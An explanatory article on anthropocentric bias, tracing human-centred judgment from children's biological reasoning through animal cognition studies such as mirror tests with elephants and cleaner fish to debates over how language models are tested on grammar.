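# Anthropocentric bias: humans as the yardstick in judging animal and artificial minds

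## What anthropocentric bias is, and how it was found in children's reasoning

Anthropocentric bias is the tendency to judge another being, such as an animal or a machine, by human standards without good reason, and so to overlook abilities that differ from ours. Developmental psychologists found a form of human-centred judgment in children in the 1980s. In the 1990s, some researchers who studied animal minds began to see the human standard as a fault in their own methods. Since about 2019, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether it also distorts tests of AI systems. Most of the debate about AI concerns language models, which developers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks.

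The better-known error is anthropomorphism. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) define it broadly enough to cover dressing a Chihuahua as a baby. For judging what a being can do, a narrower definition is more useful, in which anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to a non-human being without sufficient evidence. Someone judging whether a being has a given ability can be right or wrong to say that it does, and right or wrong to say that it doesn't.

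| | The being has the ability | The being lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge grants it** | Correct | Anthropomorphism |
| **The judge denies it** | Anthropocentric bias | Correct |

The table's labels are a little too neat. A person can deny a real ability because of a broken instrument rather than a human standard, and can also anthropomorphise and be right by luck. But the table shows why correcting one error can produce the other. The judge chooses the row, "granted" or "denied", without knowing which column the being belongs in. Suppose researchers worry about anthropomorphism and demand stronger evidence before they grant an ability, as Morgan's canon, an 1894 rule for explaining animal behaviour, in effect requires. They will stop granting the ability to some beings that lack it, which is an improvement, but also to some that have it. Relaxing the demand does the reverse.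 Only better evidence about the being itself reduces both errors at once.

That evidence comes mostly from tests, and a test measures performance, which is how closely behaviour on a task meets the task's standard of success. The tester usually wants to know about competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A child who can add but does not understand the examiner's language will fail a sum despite having the competence. Conversely, a child who says "yes" to everything will get full marks on a quiz about which animals have hearts, if all the animals on it do, without knowing what a heart is.

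Anthropocentric bias is different from the moral view that human interests matter most. A person can hold that view and still judge every animal's abilities correctly. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) found this view less often in children's choices than in adults'.

### Carey's omentum task

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, described the founding experiment in her 1985 book *Conceptual Change in Childhood*. She worked in Boston with adults and with children aged four to ten. An interviewer showed each child one picture, of a person, a dog or a bee, and taught the child that this kind of thing has an omentum, a little green thing inside it. Omentum is a real anatomical term, but hardly any child knows it, so the children had no earlier beliefs about it to rely on. Some days later the interviewer asked which other things have an omentum, from animals to the sun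 and garlic presses. Psychologists use the term projection for inferring that a property known to belong to one kind of thing, the base, also belongs to another, the target.

Carey looked at the pattern of children's answers to questions such as "Do dogs have an omentum?", which have no correct answer for a child who has only heard about people. Medin, Waxman and colleagues (2010) summarise the findings in *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning*. Four-year-olds who had learned that people have an omentum projected it widely to other animals, and more readily the more an animal resembled a person. Those who had learned about a dog or a bee projected it to few other animals. Carey took two patterns as signs of human-centred reasoning: a human advantage, in which projection to other animals was stronger from people than from dogs or bees, and a human–dog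 asymmetry, in which children inferred more readily from human to dog than from dog to human. The human advantage could outweigh resemblance. Medin and Waxman (2006), in *Interpreting Asymmetries of Projection in Children's Inductive Reasoning*, note that the youngest children were more likely to say that bugs have an omentum after hearing about people than after hearing about bees. Older children and adults showed neither sign.

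Carey's explanation was that young children have no separate biology and understand animals through psychology, as things that want and act. People are the best example of such things, so children readily extend what they know about people to other animals, but do poorly in the other direction. On her original account, children develop a biology in which humans are one animal among many somewhere between the ages of seven and ten. She called this conceptual change, by which she meant something stronger than learning more facts. Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev later illustrated the difference in *Theories of Development* with Carey's three-year-old daughter, who found it funny that statues are not alive and yet you can still see them, since her grandfather was dead and nobody would see him again. The girl had one concept where adults have several (alive, real, present), and her mother's explanation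 failed because it used distinctions the girl did not yet have.

They also report a study of adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs reasoning but spares language and the ability to learn facts. These adults had about as much factual knowledge as ordinary twelve-year-olds, but none had the understanding of life, death and inheritance that ordinary six-year-olds reach. This is good evidence that knowing facts is not enough to understand biology. It is less directly relevant to the omentum task, which raises the question of why children rely on humans in particular.

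### Do children just know people best?

A simpler explanation is that city children know a great deal about people and very little about any other animal. Kayoko Inagaki and Giyoo Hatano tested this in Japan by comparing urban children who had raised goldfish at home with those who had not. Waxman and Medin, in *Experience and Cultural Models Matter*, report that only the children without goldfish showed the human-centred pattern. Those who had raised goldfish extended biological facts both to things that resemble people and to things that resemble goldfish. On this view, city children reason from humans because humans are the animal they know best, and a child who knew another animal well would reason from that one too.

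Medin and Waxman find two gaps in the familiarity account. First, nobody had tested whether children who raise goldfish infer more strongly from goldfish to turtles than from turtles to goldfish, the comparison that would match Carey's asymmetry. Second, it is not obvious why a child who knows little about dogs should hold back from generalising. Practice at telling things apart usually makes people generalise more narrowly, so one could equally expect a child who knows more to be more cautious.

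Their own proposal focuses on the target of the inference rather than the base. In everyday American English, "animal" includes people in one sense and contrasts with them in another. When children are asked whether people have what dogs have, the contrast comes to mind and blocks the inference, but it usually doesn't when they are asked whether dogs have what people have. In one experiment that Medin and colleagues describe, children who had started from an animal often remarked that humans are not animals, while children who had started from a human almost never did. If this is right, the human–dog asymmetry comes from setting humans apart from animals, not from using them as a yardstick.

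### Chicago, Shawano and the Menominee reservation

By the 2000s the finding was in some doubt. Researchers who worked with rural and non-Western children had not found the human-centred pattern, but they had also changed the procedure. They tested children immediately after teaching them and gave each child several bases in turn. With those changes the pattern disappeared even among city children. Medin and colleagues therefore returned to a design close to Carey's. They interviewed 381 children, aged four to ten, in a Chicago magnet school, in the small Wisconsin town of Shawano (mostly farmland, European American families) and on the neighbouring Menominee reservation. On the first day the experimenter taught each child that either people or dogs have an omentum and drew it as a small yellow circle in the belly. A day or two later the same experimenter showed the child sixteen photographs,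 from a bear to a pencil, and asked whether each kind of thing has an omentum. The researchers excluded sixteen children who did not attribute an omentum even to the kind they had been taught about, and seven who said "yes" to everything.

The four- and five-year-olds came out like this.

| Children aged 4–5 | Human advantage (people a stronger base than dogs) | Human–dog asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
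| Chicago | Yes | Yes |
| Shawano | No, dogs were the stronger base | Yes |
| Menominee | Yes | No |

Carey's result therefore held up in the kind of children she had studied, but not robustly, since an earlier report by Waxman and Medin on 203 children from Chicago and Shawano had found the pattern only in the youngest urban group, and weakly. The paper's discussion states that neither rural group demonstrated Carey's two markers, which is true only in the sense that neither showed both. Each group showed one. Later citations have simplified the rural results further. For example, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, cite this experiment as evidence that Menominee children do not reason in a human-centred way. The Menominee children's missing asymmetry is also less certain than the table suggests, because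 the difference between the two rural groups on that measure was not statistically reliable at any age.

Beliefs about bears explain some of the Menominee pattern. In the Menominee origin story humans came from the bear, and the bear clan is the largest on the reservation. The youngest Menominee children projected the omentum from people to bears at a rate of 0.86, against 0.67 in Chicago and 0.52 in Shawano. A child who thinks of bears as kin will score as human-centred on Carey's first measure, but it would be odd to call that child's outlook anthropocentric. The term may cover two habits. In one of its education awards, NSF, the US science-funding agency, uses "anthropocentric thinking" both for treating humans as a biological exception and for understanding other living things by comparing them with people. The first habit sets humans apart from other living things and the second likens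 other living things to humans, so it is not surprising that some communities show one without the other.

When the fact was about people, the youngest children in Shawano projected it about as much as the youngest in Chicago and the Menominee children did. When it was about dogs, Shawano children projected it to eagles and trout, while Chicago children mostly did not. The urban children's human-centredness therefore lay in drawing fewer conclusions from facts about other animals, rather than unusually many from facts about people.

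That partly fits the familiarity account. Two thirds of the Shawano children had a dog at home, compared with 17 per cent in Chicago. But nearly as many Menominee children had one, and they projected less from dogs than their Shawano neighbours did. Pet ownership also had no reliable effect on a child's answers. Medin and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Menominee dogs may more often live outdoors, so that children learn less about them, or Menominee children may think more about ecological relations and see a domestic dog as a poor guide to wild animals. By age nine or ten, children in all three places projected more from the dog than from the human.

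### Three-year-olds and storybook bears

A defender of Carey could still argue that rural children pass through the same stage but leave it sooner. Testing younger children is a way to check this, and Herrmann, Waxman and Medin (2010), in *Anthropocentrism is not the first step in children's reasoning*, adapted the task for three-year-olds by using puppets that were sometimes right and sometimes silly. In one experiment with 64 urban children aged three or five, the five-year-olds showed the usual human-centred pattern, but the three-year-olds generalised from humans to other animals in the same way as from other animals to humans.

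This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all children start from a human-centred view. The rest of Carey's theory is less affected, because children may still have to rebuild their concepts of life and death at six or seven even if they did not start by treating people as the model animal. Children also do not develop the five-year-olds' pattern in every culture. In *Humans Are Animals, Too* (Boise State Public Radio, 2016), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes a study by Andrea Taverna, with Medin and Waxman, of 44 children and adults from an indigenous community in the Argentine Chaco. Neither age group favoured humans as a base. They distinguished humans from other animals, but also made heavy use of a category that included both.

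If urban children pick up the pattern between the ages of three and five, they must get it from their surroundings, and picture books are a likely source. In *Humans (really) are animals*, Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) taught 62 urban five-year-olds that either people or dogs have "andro" inside them. An experimenter then read to each child for about three minutes, either from a Berenstain Bears story, whose bears wear clothes and hold birthday parties, or from an animal encyclopedia with photographs of bears foraging and building dens. The children were then asked the usual questions.

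Children who had learned that dogs have andro extended it to a bear at a rate of 0.94 after reading the encyclopedia and 0.69 after reading the Berenstain Bears. After the story, children extended andro to other animals clearly more often if they had learned about it in people (0.83) than in dogs (0.54). After the encyclopedia, the rate for dogs (0.81) was almost as high as the rate for people (0.87). Children who had learned about dogs extended andro to humans at a rate of 0.56 after the encyclopedia and 0.25 after the story.

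The groups were small. With 62 children in four conditions, 0.94 against 0.69 is fifteen children out of sixteen against eleven. The direct test of whether the book changed the human–dog asymmetry was not significant (p = 0.152). There was also no group without a book. Since urban five-year-olds tend to show the human-centred pattern anyway, the story may have brought it out, or may only have left it unchanged while the encyclopedia suppressed it. Either way, children reasoned about animals as animals after three minutes with the encyclopedia's pictures, which means that the standard task had failed to reveal an ability they already had.

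The book was anthropomorphic, but it led children to reason anthropocentrically. This is odd because the two errors sit in opposite corners of the table at the start of this section, and a talking bear might have been expected to bring bears and people closer together. In the experiments reported in *Do cavies talk?*, preschoolers who had seen an animal humanised in a book were more likely to credit that animal with human traits. But Waxman and colleagues found that children also became less likely to extend what they knew about dogs to the humanised bear. Such a bear is interesting for its likeness to people, and facts about dogs no longer seem relevant to it. Both errors can come from using humans as the standard of comparison, and discouraging anthropomorphism will not necessarily change that.

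### University students

The psychologist John Coley and the biologist Kimberly Tanner have argued that adults still reason in human-centred ways, which they were expected to outgrow. They trace many misconceptions in biology to three intuitive ways of thinking: that things in nature happen for a purpose, that members of a category share a hidden essence, and that humans are the reference point. Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science* describes their test of 137 undergraduates, about half of them biology majors. The students rated their agreement with six misconceptions, each linked to one of the three ways of thinking, and wrote down their reasons. Of the biology majors, 93 per cent agreed with at least one misconception, as did 98 per cent of the others. These figures combine all three ways of thinking, so they show how common the misconceptions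 are but little about human-centred thinking in particular.

Critics in biology education objected to the idea that students reason from a fixed framework. They concluded from their own study that such thinking does not stay stable across contexts, because students' answers seemed to depend on how they interpreted each statement. The five-year-olds who changed their pattern after a few pages about bears would fit that description well.

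A larger study from 2025, *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts*, partly supports both sides. It asked 807 undergraduates at two American universities to explain five core ideas, including evolution, in their own words. Most used some intuitive language of the kind Coley and Tanner describe, and the amount varied with the topic, as the critics would predict. Students who used it also agreed more strongly with misconceptions, and human-focused language accounted for the connection. This is a correlation, and a poor understanding of evolution may be what leads a student to use human examples. The urban-rural gap seems not to last, as a 2026 conference poster, *Anthropocentric Thinking about Antibiotic Resistance and Ecosystems*, reports similar rates of human-centred reasoning in students from rural and urban homes.

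### Bodies and minds

All of these studies concern inferences about bodies and living processes. As in judgments of minds, the person starts from the human case and asks how far it extends. The studies do not show that childhood reasoning causes the bias of scientists who test animals or of engineers who evaluate AI systems, and no one has tracked children from the omentum task into research careers to find out.

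There is also some reason to expect judgments about animals' minds to follow a different pattern from children's guesses about omenta. Neldner and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities, from Zambia to Japan, and asked whether animals have thoughts and feelings and whether these are like ours. People generally said that animals have both. Answers about human-like feelings varied with culture, but in every society people denied that animals think as humans do, from early childhood on and with little change over the lifespan. Children's guesses about omenta, by contrast, vary with age, community and the book most recently read to them. Animal thought may well differ from human thought, so the denial need not be a mistake. It becomes a bias only when a person rates an animal's abilities low because of the difference itself.

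## Human standards in research on animal minds

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one suffices, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to raise the latch. He then took weeks to get the movement right. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have made the mistake the rule guards against, and supposed that Tony understood latches.

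About ten years later a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A committee of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. If the questioner did not know the answer, or stood out of sight, Hans was nearly always wrong. Without noticing, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

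The best argument for Morgan's canon is that people see human thought in simple behaviour without trying to, even when they are as sincere as von Osten or as competent as the committee. An explanation in terms of thought also fits almost any result, whereas the explanation that Hans stops tapping when the questioner's head comes up predicts exactly when he will fail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner writes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that researchers apply the canon by looking for a task that an animal could not solve by reflex, instinct or simple association, and seeing whether it succeeds. Morgan added in the 1903 edition of his book that researchers may still appeal to a higher faculty if they have independent evidence that the animal has it.

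Hans did have a remarkable ability, though, to read movements so small that the people making them were unaware of them. His admirers had been looking for arithmetic, and the canon would not have led anyone to look for something else, because it only limits what people may credit an animal with.

### Anthropodenial, anthropofabulation, anthropectomy

In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite error anthropodenial. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, summarises it as rejecting in advance any hypothesis that attributes human-like mental features to animals, however they behave. De Waal argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. This argument is reasonable for chimpanzees but much weaker for elephants, whose close relatives include golden moles and dugongs. Byrne, Bates and Moss (2009) point out in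 *Elephant cognition in primate perspective* that any mental resemblance between elephants and humans must have evolved separately.

The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005) that researchers can determine whether they are making the mistake of anthropomorphism or anthropodenial only from evidence about the particular animal, not from a general rule. His argument applies to both Morgan's and de Waal's appeals to simplicity.

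Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a combination of two habits. The first is tying an ability to the way humans happen to exercise it, such as assuming that only animals that navigate by sight could have a mental map, when a bat might build one from echoes. The second is overrating how well humans do, so that animals are judged by a standard that people do not meet either. We overrate ourselves because introspection makes our thinking seem more rational and less dependent on circumstances than it is.

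In 2014 the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss introduced the term "anthropectomy", from the Greek for cutting out the human, for wrongly denying an animal a human trait. They mainly argued against the belief that denial is the safe choice. An experimenter usually starts from a null hypothesis, such as that the animal chooses at random, and rejects it only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. Failing to reject this hypothesis does not show that it is true, especially when the experiment has only three subjects, so researchers who then write that the species lacks the ability are treating an inconclusive result as a negative one.

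Suppose an elephant looks at its reflection and ignores a paint mark on its own head. A researcher committed to anthropodenial would have assumed before the test that elephants have no sense of self, and would have explained away the result even if the elephant had touched the mark. A researcher commits anthropofabulation by comparing the elephant with an imagined human who always inspects such marks, without checking how many people do. Concluding from the untouched mark that elephants cannot recognise themselves would be anthropectomy if they actually can.

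### Elephants, mirrors and a plastic cube

Elephants have taken the mirror test, which the American psychologist Gordon Gallup devised for chimpanzees and published in 1970. Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026) recounts how he let four chimpanzees get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow and an ear of each. Back at the mirror, all four touched the marks. Monkeys did not, and Gallup concluded that chimpanzees are self-aware and monkeys aren't.

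Daniel Povinelli tested two Asian elephants with a mirror in 1989. They failed the mark test, although they could use the mirror to find food, according to *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*. In *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) suspected that the mirror was the problem, because it had been fairly small and out of reach of the elephants' trunks. They built one measuring 244 by 244 centimetres, sturdy enough for elephants to handle, and put it in a yard at the Bronx Zoo for three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty. None of the three treated the reflection as another elephant. Maxine and Patty tried to climb the wall the mirror hung on and look behind it. All three elephants moved their heads rhythmically in and out of view and brought food to eat in front of the mirror.

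For the mark test, a keeper painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and a cross of colourless paint on the other, to control for smell and touch. Happy went to the mirror, left, came back some minutes later and left again. She then began touching the white cross while out of view of the mirror, returned to the mirror and touched the cross again. She made twelve touches at the mirror or within ninety seconds of leaving it, all on or near the white cross rather than the colourless one. Maxine and Patty ignored their marks. Happy ignored hers on two later marking days that week, and all three elephants ignored theirs two months later.

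Plotnik and colleagues call Happy's touches compelling evidence that the species can recognise itself. But the touches come from one animal on one day. There was also no trial with a visible mark and a covered mirror, because each elephant had a companion who might have reacted to the paint. The researchers plausibly explain the failures by noting that elephants groom by throwing dust and mud over themselves, so a spot of paint may not matter to them. The 1989 study used different elephants as well as a smaller mirror, so comparing the two studies does not show that the larger mirror made the difference. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* describes research in which more chimpanzees examined themselves with a small mirror than with a large one.

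Another approach does not use a mirror. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) asked elephants to pick up and hand over a stick tied to the mat they were standing on. The elephants could do this only after stepping off the mat, and they stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they had no need to. This is evidence that elephants take account of their own bodies, but not that they recognise their faces.

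Elephants had done badly at tasks that chimpanzees solve by reaching for food with a stick. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) at first saw the same result in three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The elephants scratched themselves and hit the walls with bamboo sticks, but never used them to reach fruit. The researchers then hung fruit on a branch outdoors, above trunk height, and supplied sticks and something to stand on: a large plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, and an aluminium tub for the two females.

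For six sessions Kandula did not use the cube to get food. In the seventh he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the branch down. In the next session he used it nine times, sometimes to reach blossoms on a tree. Later he fetched the cube from places where he could not see it when he entered the yard, and used a tractor tyre or a large ball when it was missing.

Foerder and colleagues blame the sticks for the earlier failures. Experimenters had treated the trunk as a hand, but it is also a nose, and an elephant that grips a stick curls back the tip it would use to smell and feel for the food. The cube left Kandula's trunk free. This is a good explanation of why sticks were a poor test for him, but it does not explain the females' results. In 28 sessions neither of them moved the tub, which would also have left their trunks free. Both had been trained to push large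 objects, and one of them, Kandula's mother, had moved things to stand on when she was young. So the study shows that one elephant could solve the problem and that researchers should not have concluded from the stick experiments that elephants can't, but it is much weaker evidence about elephants in general. The researchers leave open whether "insight" is the right word for what Kandula did.

### Apes and children

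In the elephant studies, the human standard was built into the equipment. When experimenters compare apes directly with children, a human standard can also enter through differences in how they treat the two groups. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that had credited children with better social understanding than apes. In all nine, the apes took the test in cages and the children did not. The test procedures also differed in every study, and the ages of the apes and children overlapped in only one.

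One of these studies compared one-year-old children with apes whose average age was nearly eighteen. It tested whether they would gesture towards something out of reach from where they were or first go as close to it as they could. About half the children gestured from where they were, and none of the ten apes did. The researchers took this as a sign of a uniquely human sense of common ground with others. But the children were less than two metres from the toys, while the apes were six metres from the food. When Leavens's group offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the children's distance, roughly half gestured from where they were. This shows that the difference in distance could have produced the original result. It does not prove that apes and children are alike, because the two studies differed in many other ways.

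Upbringing causes a similar problem. In another of the nine studies, children did better than eight apes at following a pointing finger to hidden food. Two of the apes had grown up among people and did about as well as the children. Two apes is a very small sample, but the average for all eight doesn't show how well these two did.

Researchers sometimes interpreted results unequally as well. In a 1999 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees took account of where a person's eyes were looking in a condition where three-year-olds did not. The experimenters had argued that someone who understands attention would ignore the eyes there, so they counted the chimpanzees' better discrimination as poorer understanding. Other researchers later gave the task to human adults, who responded like the chimpanzees, which suggests that the original interpretation was close to a pure case of anthropofabulation.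 According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the late primatologist Christophe Boesch complained of the same double standard in research on culture, saying that researchers ask for proof that ape traditions spread by imitation or teaching but take this for granted in humans.

### What a passed test leaves open

Fairer test conditions do not answer the sceptics' main objection, which is about how to interpret animals' successes. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli argue that animals respond to relations they can perceive, and that only humans reinterpret these relations in terms of unobservable causes and mental states. A chimpanzee might beg from people who face it because such people have fed it before, without understanding that they can see it. Some of the evidence fits this well. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees begged from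 a person facing them rather than one facing away, but chose at random between two people facing them when one had a bucket over their head. This pattern is more informative than failure alone because it suggests which cue the animals use. Leavens and colleagues think later experiments have refuted this one, but their own argument also limits what success can show. They hold that nobody can measure a hidden mental cause. If so, an ape's pointing cannot prove that it has one, any more than failing to point can prove that it lacks one.

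In 2010, the Canadian psychologist Sara Shettleworth defended "killjoy" explanations, which attribute an animal's success to simple mechanisms. Her defense is harder to call anthropocentric because she argued that such mechanisms also produce much of what humans do, so these explanations need not rank the animal below us.

A trained animal can pass a test for the wrong reason. In 1981 B. F. Skinner and colleagues reported rewarding three pigeons for using a mirror to find marks on the walls of their box. The pigeons then used the mirror to find marks on their own chests. Gallup answered that this was like teaching someone the answers to an intelligence test, and that only untrained behaviour should count.

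Sceptics also complain that researchers who believe in an animal's abilities can keep changing a test until an animal passes. This complaint could be made about the results for Happy and Kandula, each the only one of three elephants to succeed. But changing a test does not always produce a pass. When researchers marked marmosets with chocolate cream, which the monkeys love, instead of paint, the marmosets still failed the mirror test and tried to eat the cream they saw in the mirror.

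### The cleaner fish

Masanori Kohda, a biologist in Osaka, seems at first to have done what the sceptics complain of. According to Distillations, he gave the mirror test to a species of cichlid, which paid little attention to the marks. When he couldn't find a mark that these fish would care about, he switched to the cleaner wrasse, which eats small parasites off other fish. A brown spot looks like one of these parasites. In his team's 2019 study, three of four wrasses with a brown mark on the throat scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after looking in a mirror.

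De Waal, one of the doubters, wrote in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that it took "generous interpretations" to class this behaviour as self-inspection, and objected that many fish scrape themselves anyway. Kohda's team has since tried to rule out the rival explanations. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that 37 of 38 wrasses passed with brown marks, while none of ten passed with blue or green marks of the same size and material in the same place. The colour should not have mattered if the fish were only reacting to throat irritation from the injected dye.

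| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What the fish did |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a mark on any fish sets off scraping, much as yawning spreads | Scraping at the sight of another marked wrasse | They did not scrape |
| The fish only notices that the reflection moves when it moves | No scraping at a still photograph | They scraped after seeing a marked photograph of themselves, but not of a stranger |
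| The fish slowly learns a response to the mirror | No scraping in the first hours | Six of nine scraped within two hours |

*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the two-hour result, from nine wrasses that were marked before they had ever seen a mirror. Seven first attacked their reflections, and all nine then apparently tested how the image moved. Sogawa and colleagues infer that the fish had a sense of self before they met the mirror. That goes too far, because the fish could have learned quickly within the two hours. The fish also reacted to marked photographs of themselves only if they had already seen a mirror, where they could have learned that this face goes with their own body. The photographs are nevertheless the strongest evidence. A critic may call the reaction to them mere association, but would then have to explain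 what more a chimpanzee shows by touching its eyebrow.

In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda's team conceded that each of its new experiments could probably be explained without self-recognition, but argued that the experiments were harder to dismiss together. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) includes cleaner fish among species with evidence of self-recognition only "to some extent", and Tierwelt's *Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (30 November 2026) still describes the finding as disputed.

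Kohda and colleagues now suggest that many species that failed the test may have done so because the marks meant nothing to them, and that self-awareness may go back to the early ancestors of all vertebrates. Researchers could test this under fixed rules by first checking that an animal removes a certain kind of mark from a part of its body it can see, and only then putting the mark where the animal needs a mirror to see it. Nobody had done this with the marmosets. Repeated failures across species under those conditions would seriously weaken the suggestion. If its supporters explained away those failures too, they would be doing what de Waal accused the deniers of, in the opposite direction.

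Alex Jordan, who co-wrote the 2019 study, says in Sierra Club's *"Self-Aware" Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition* that the wrasse at least understands what a mirror does. He says that passing the mirror test does not make the fish as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that the test cannot distinguish between the two. He thinks chimpanzees may well be self-conscious, but that the mirror test does not establish it.

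## When a language model fails a test designed for humans

The argument about fair tests reached AI in about 2019, when Cameron Buckner extended his charge of anthropofabulation to critics of neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, which learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) answers four complaints about such networks: that they need too much data, that odd images fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their answers, and that they find loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Buckner argues that in each case the critics are comparing the network with an idealised human.

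One complaint about neural networks is that they need far more data than humans do. Developers commonly train image-recognition networks on a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, whereas a child seems to learn what a new toy looks like from a single example. Buckner argues that this comparison undercounts the child's examples. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, at a rate of perhaps ten or twelve distinct images a second. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and even makes up new ones. Recordings from sleeping rats' brains, for example, show them exploring routes through a maze that they never took while awake. If replayed and invented experiences count too, the ten minutes could be worth tens of thousands of examples.

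Buckner admits that the count is rough. Ten minutes at that rate comes to 6,000 or 7,000 images, many of them nearly identical, so the higher figure depends on how much one adds for replay and for glimpses too short to notice. The gap is also much wider in some cases. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games, while Buckner puts Lee's lifetime total at 50,000 at most. Lee would have had to replay every game about two thousand times to match the program. Still, the rebuttal shows that the figure of "one example" did not come from measuring what the child had received.

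Drawing on experiments, the psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a related case in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argues that when a machine fails, researchers should ask whether something other than missing competence caused the failure, as they do with infants and chimpanzees. For example, some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", which looks like an error no person would make. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "none of these". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same kind of restricted choice, people agreed with the networks' labels more often than chance.

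Buckner had left language out because he thought it needed its own treatment, which the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) supply in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. The paper was first released in July 2024 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026. They claim that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence only when a language model does well. Researchers then ask whether it really has the ability, but when a model does badly, they conclude that it doesn't. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows missing competence. The failure may instead come from an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the competence being tested, such as exam nerves in a student who knows the material.

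They don't survey the literature to show how common the habit is, and some asymmetry between doubting successes and doubting failures is justified. A model may have met the test questions in its training text, which can easily raise its score but will seldom lower it. The problem is the word "always", which few researchers would defend outright, though the linguist Roni Katzir comes close. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote his view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". He argues that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, while more time doesn't help a language model.

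### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Consider the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One way to find out whether a language model can tell them apart is to ask it which is better English. Another is to look at the probabilities it computes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole:

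P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1–2) × …

The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Because the two sentences differ in only one word, length and vocabulary hardly affect the comparison. Asking the model which sentence is grammatical also requires it to understand the question and report its preference in the required form. Hu and Levy, who used this example, tested six models and found that measuring probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking.

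A test's extra demands often cause younger children, but not older ones, to fail it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, checked whether the same is true of weaker models. They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For grammar they used sentence pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, so that a model that always chose the first answer would score 50 per cent.

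Models generally did better when the researchers measured the probabilities they assigned to text than when the researchers asked them questions, and the gap was smaller in larger models. This narrowing was barely statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046) but clearer for predicting the last word of a passage. The Pythia and OLMo families hardly rose above chance at any size when asked, so a researcher who had only asked would have concluded that they knew almost nothing about English grammar.

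However, none of the 13 models had been further trained to answer questions. Questions were therefore an unfamiliar kind of input for them, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about modern assistants, which are trained to answer questions.

The choice of method had already caused a public dispute. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, and reported that the models tended to say yes and could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and measured the probability the models assigned to each. The models scored at or near the maximum on every construction except clauses nested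 in the middle of other clauses, on which people also did badly, scoring 47.1 per cent.

Leivada's group replied that different standards for humans and models make AI look better than it is. They have a point, since nobody had measured probabilities for the human participants. But Hu and colleagues had also given models the exact question that the humans had answered, with the same two permitted responses. Two older models still performed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the humans when scored with the critics' own answer key. That key is questionable, because it counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43 per cent of the participants accepted sentences of that type.

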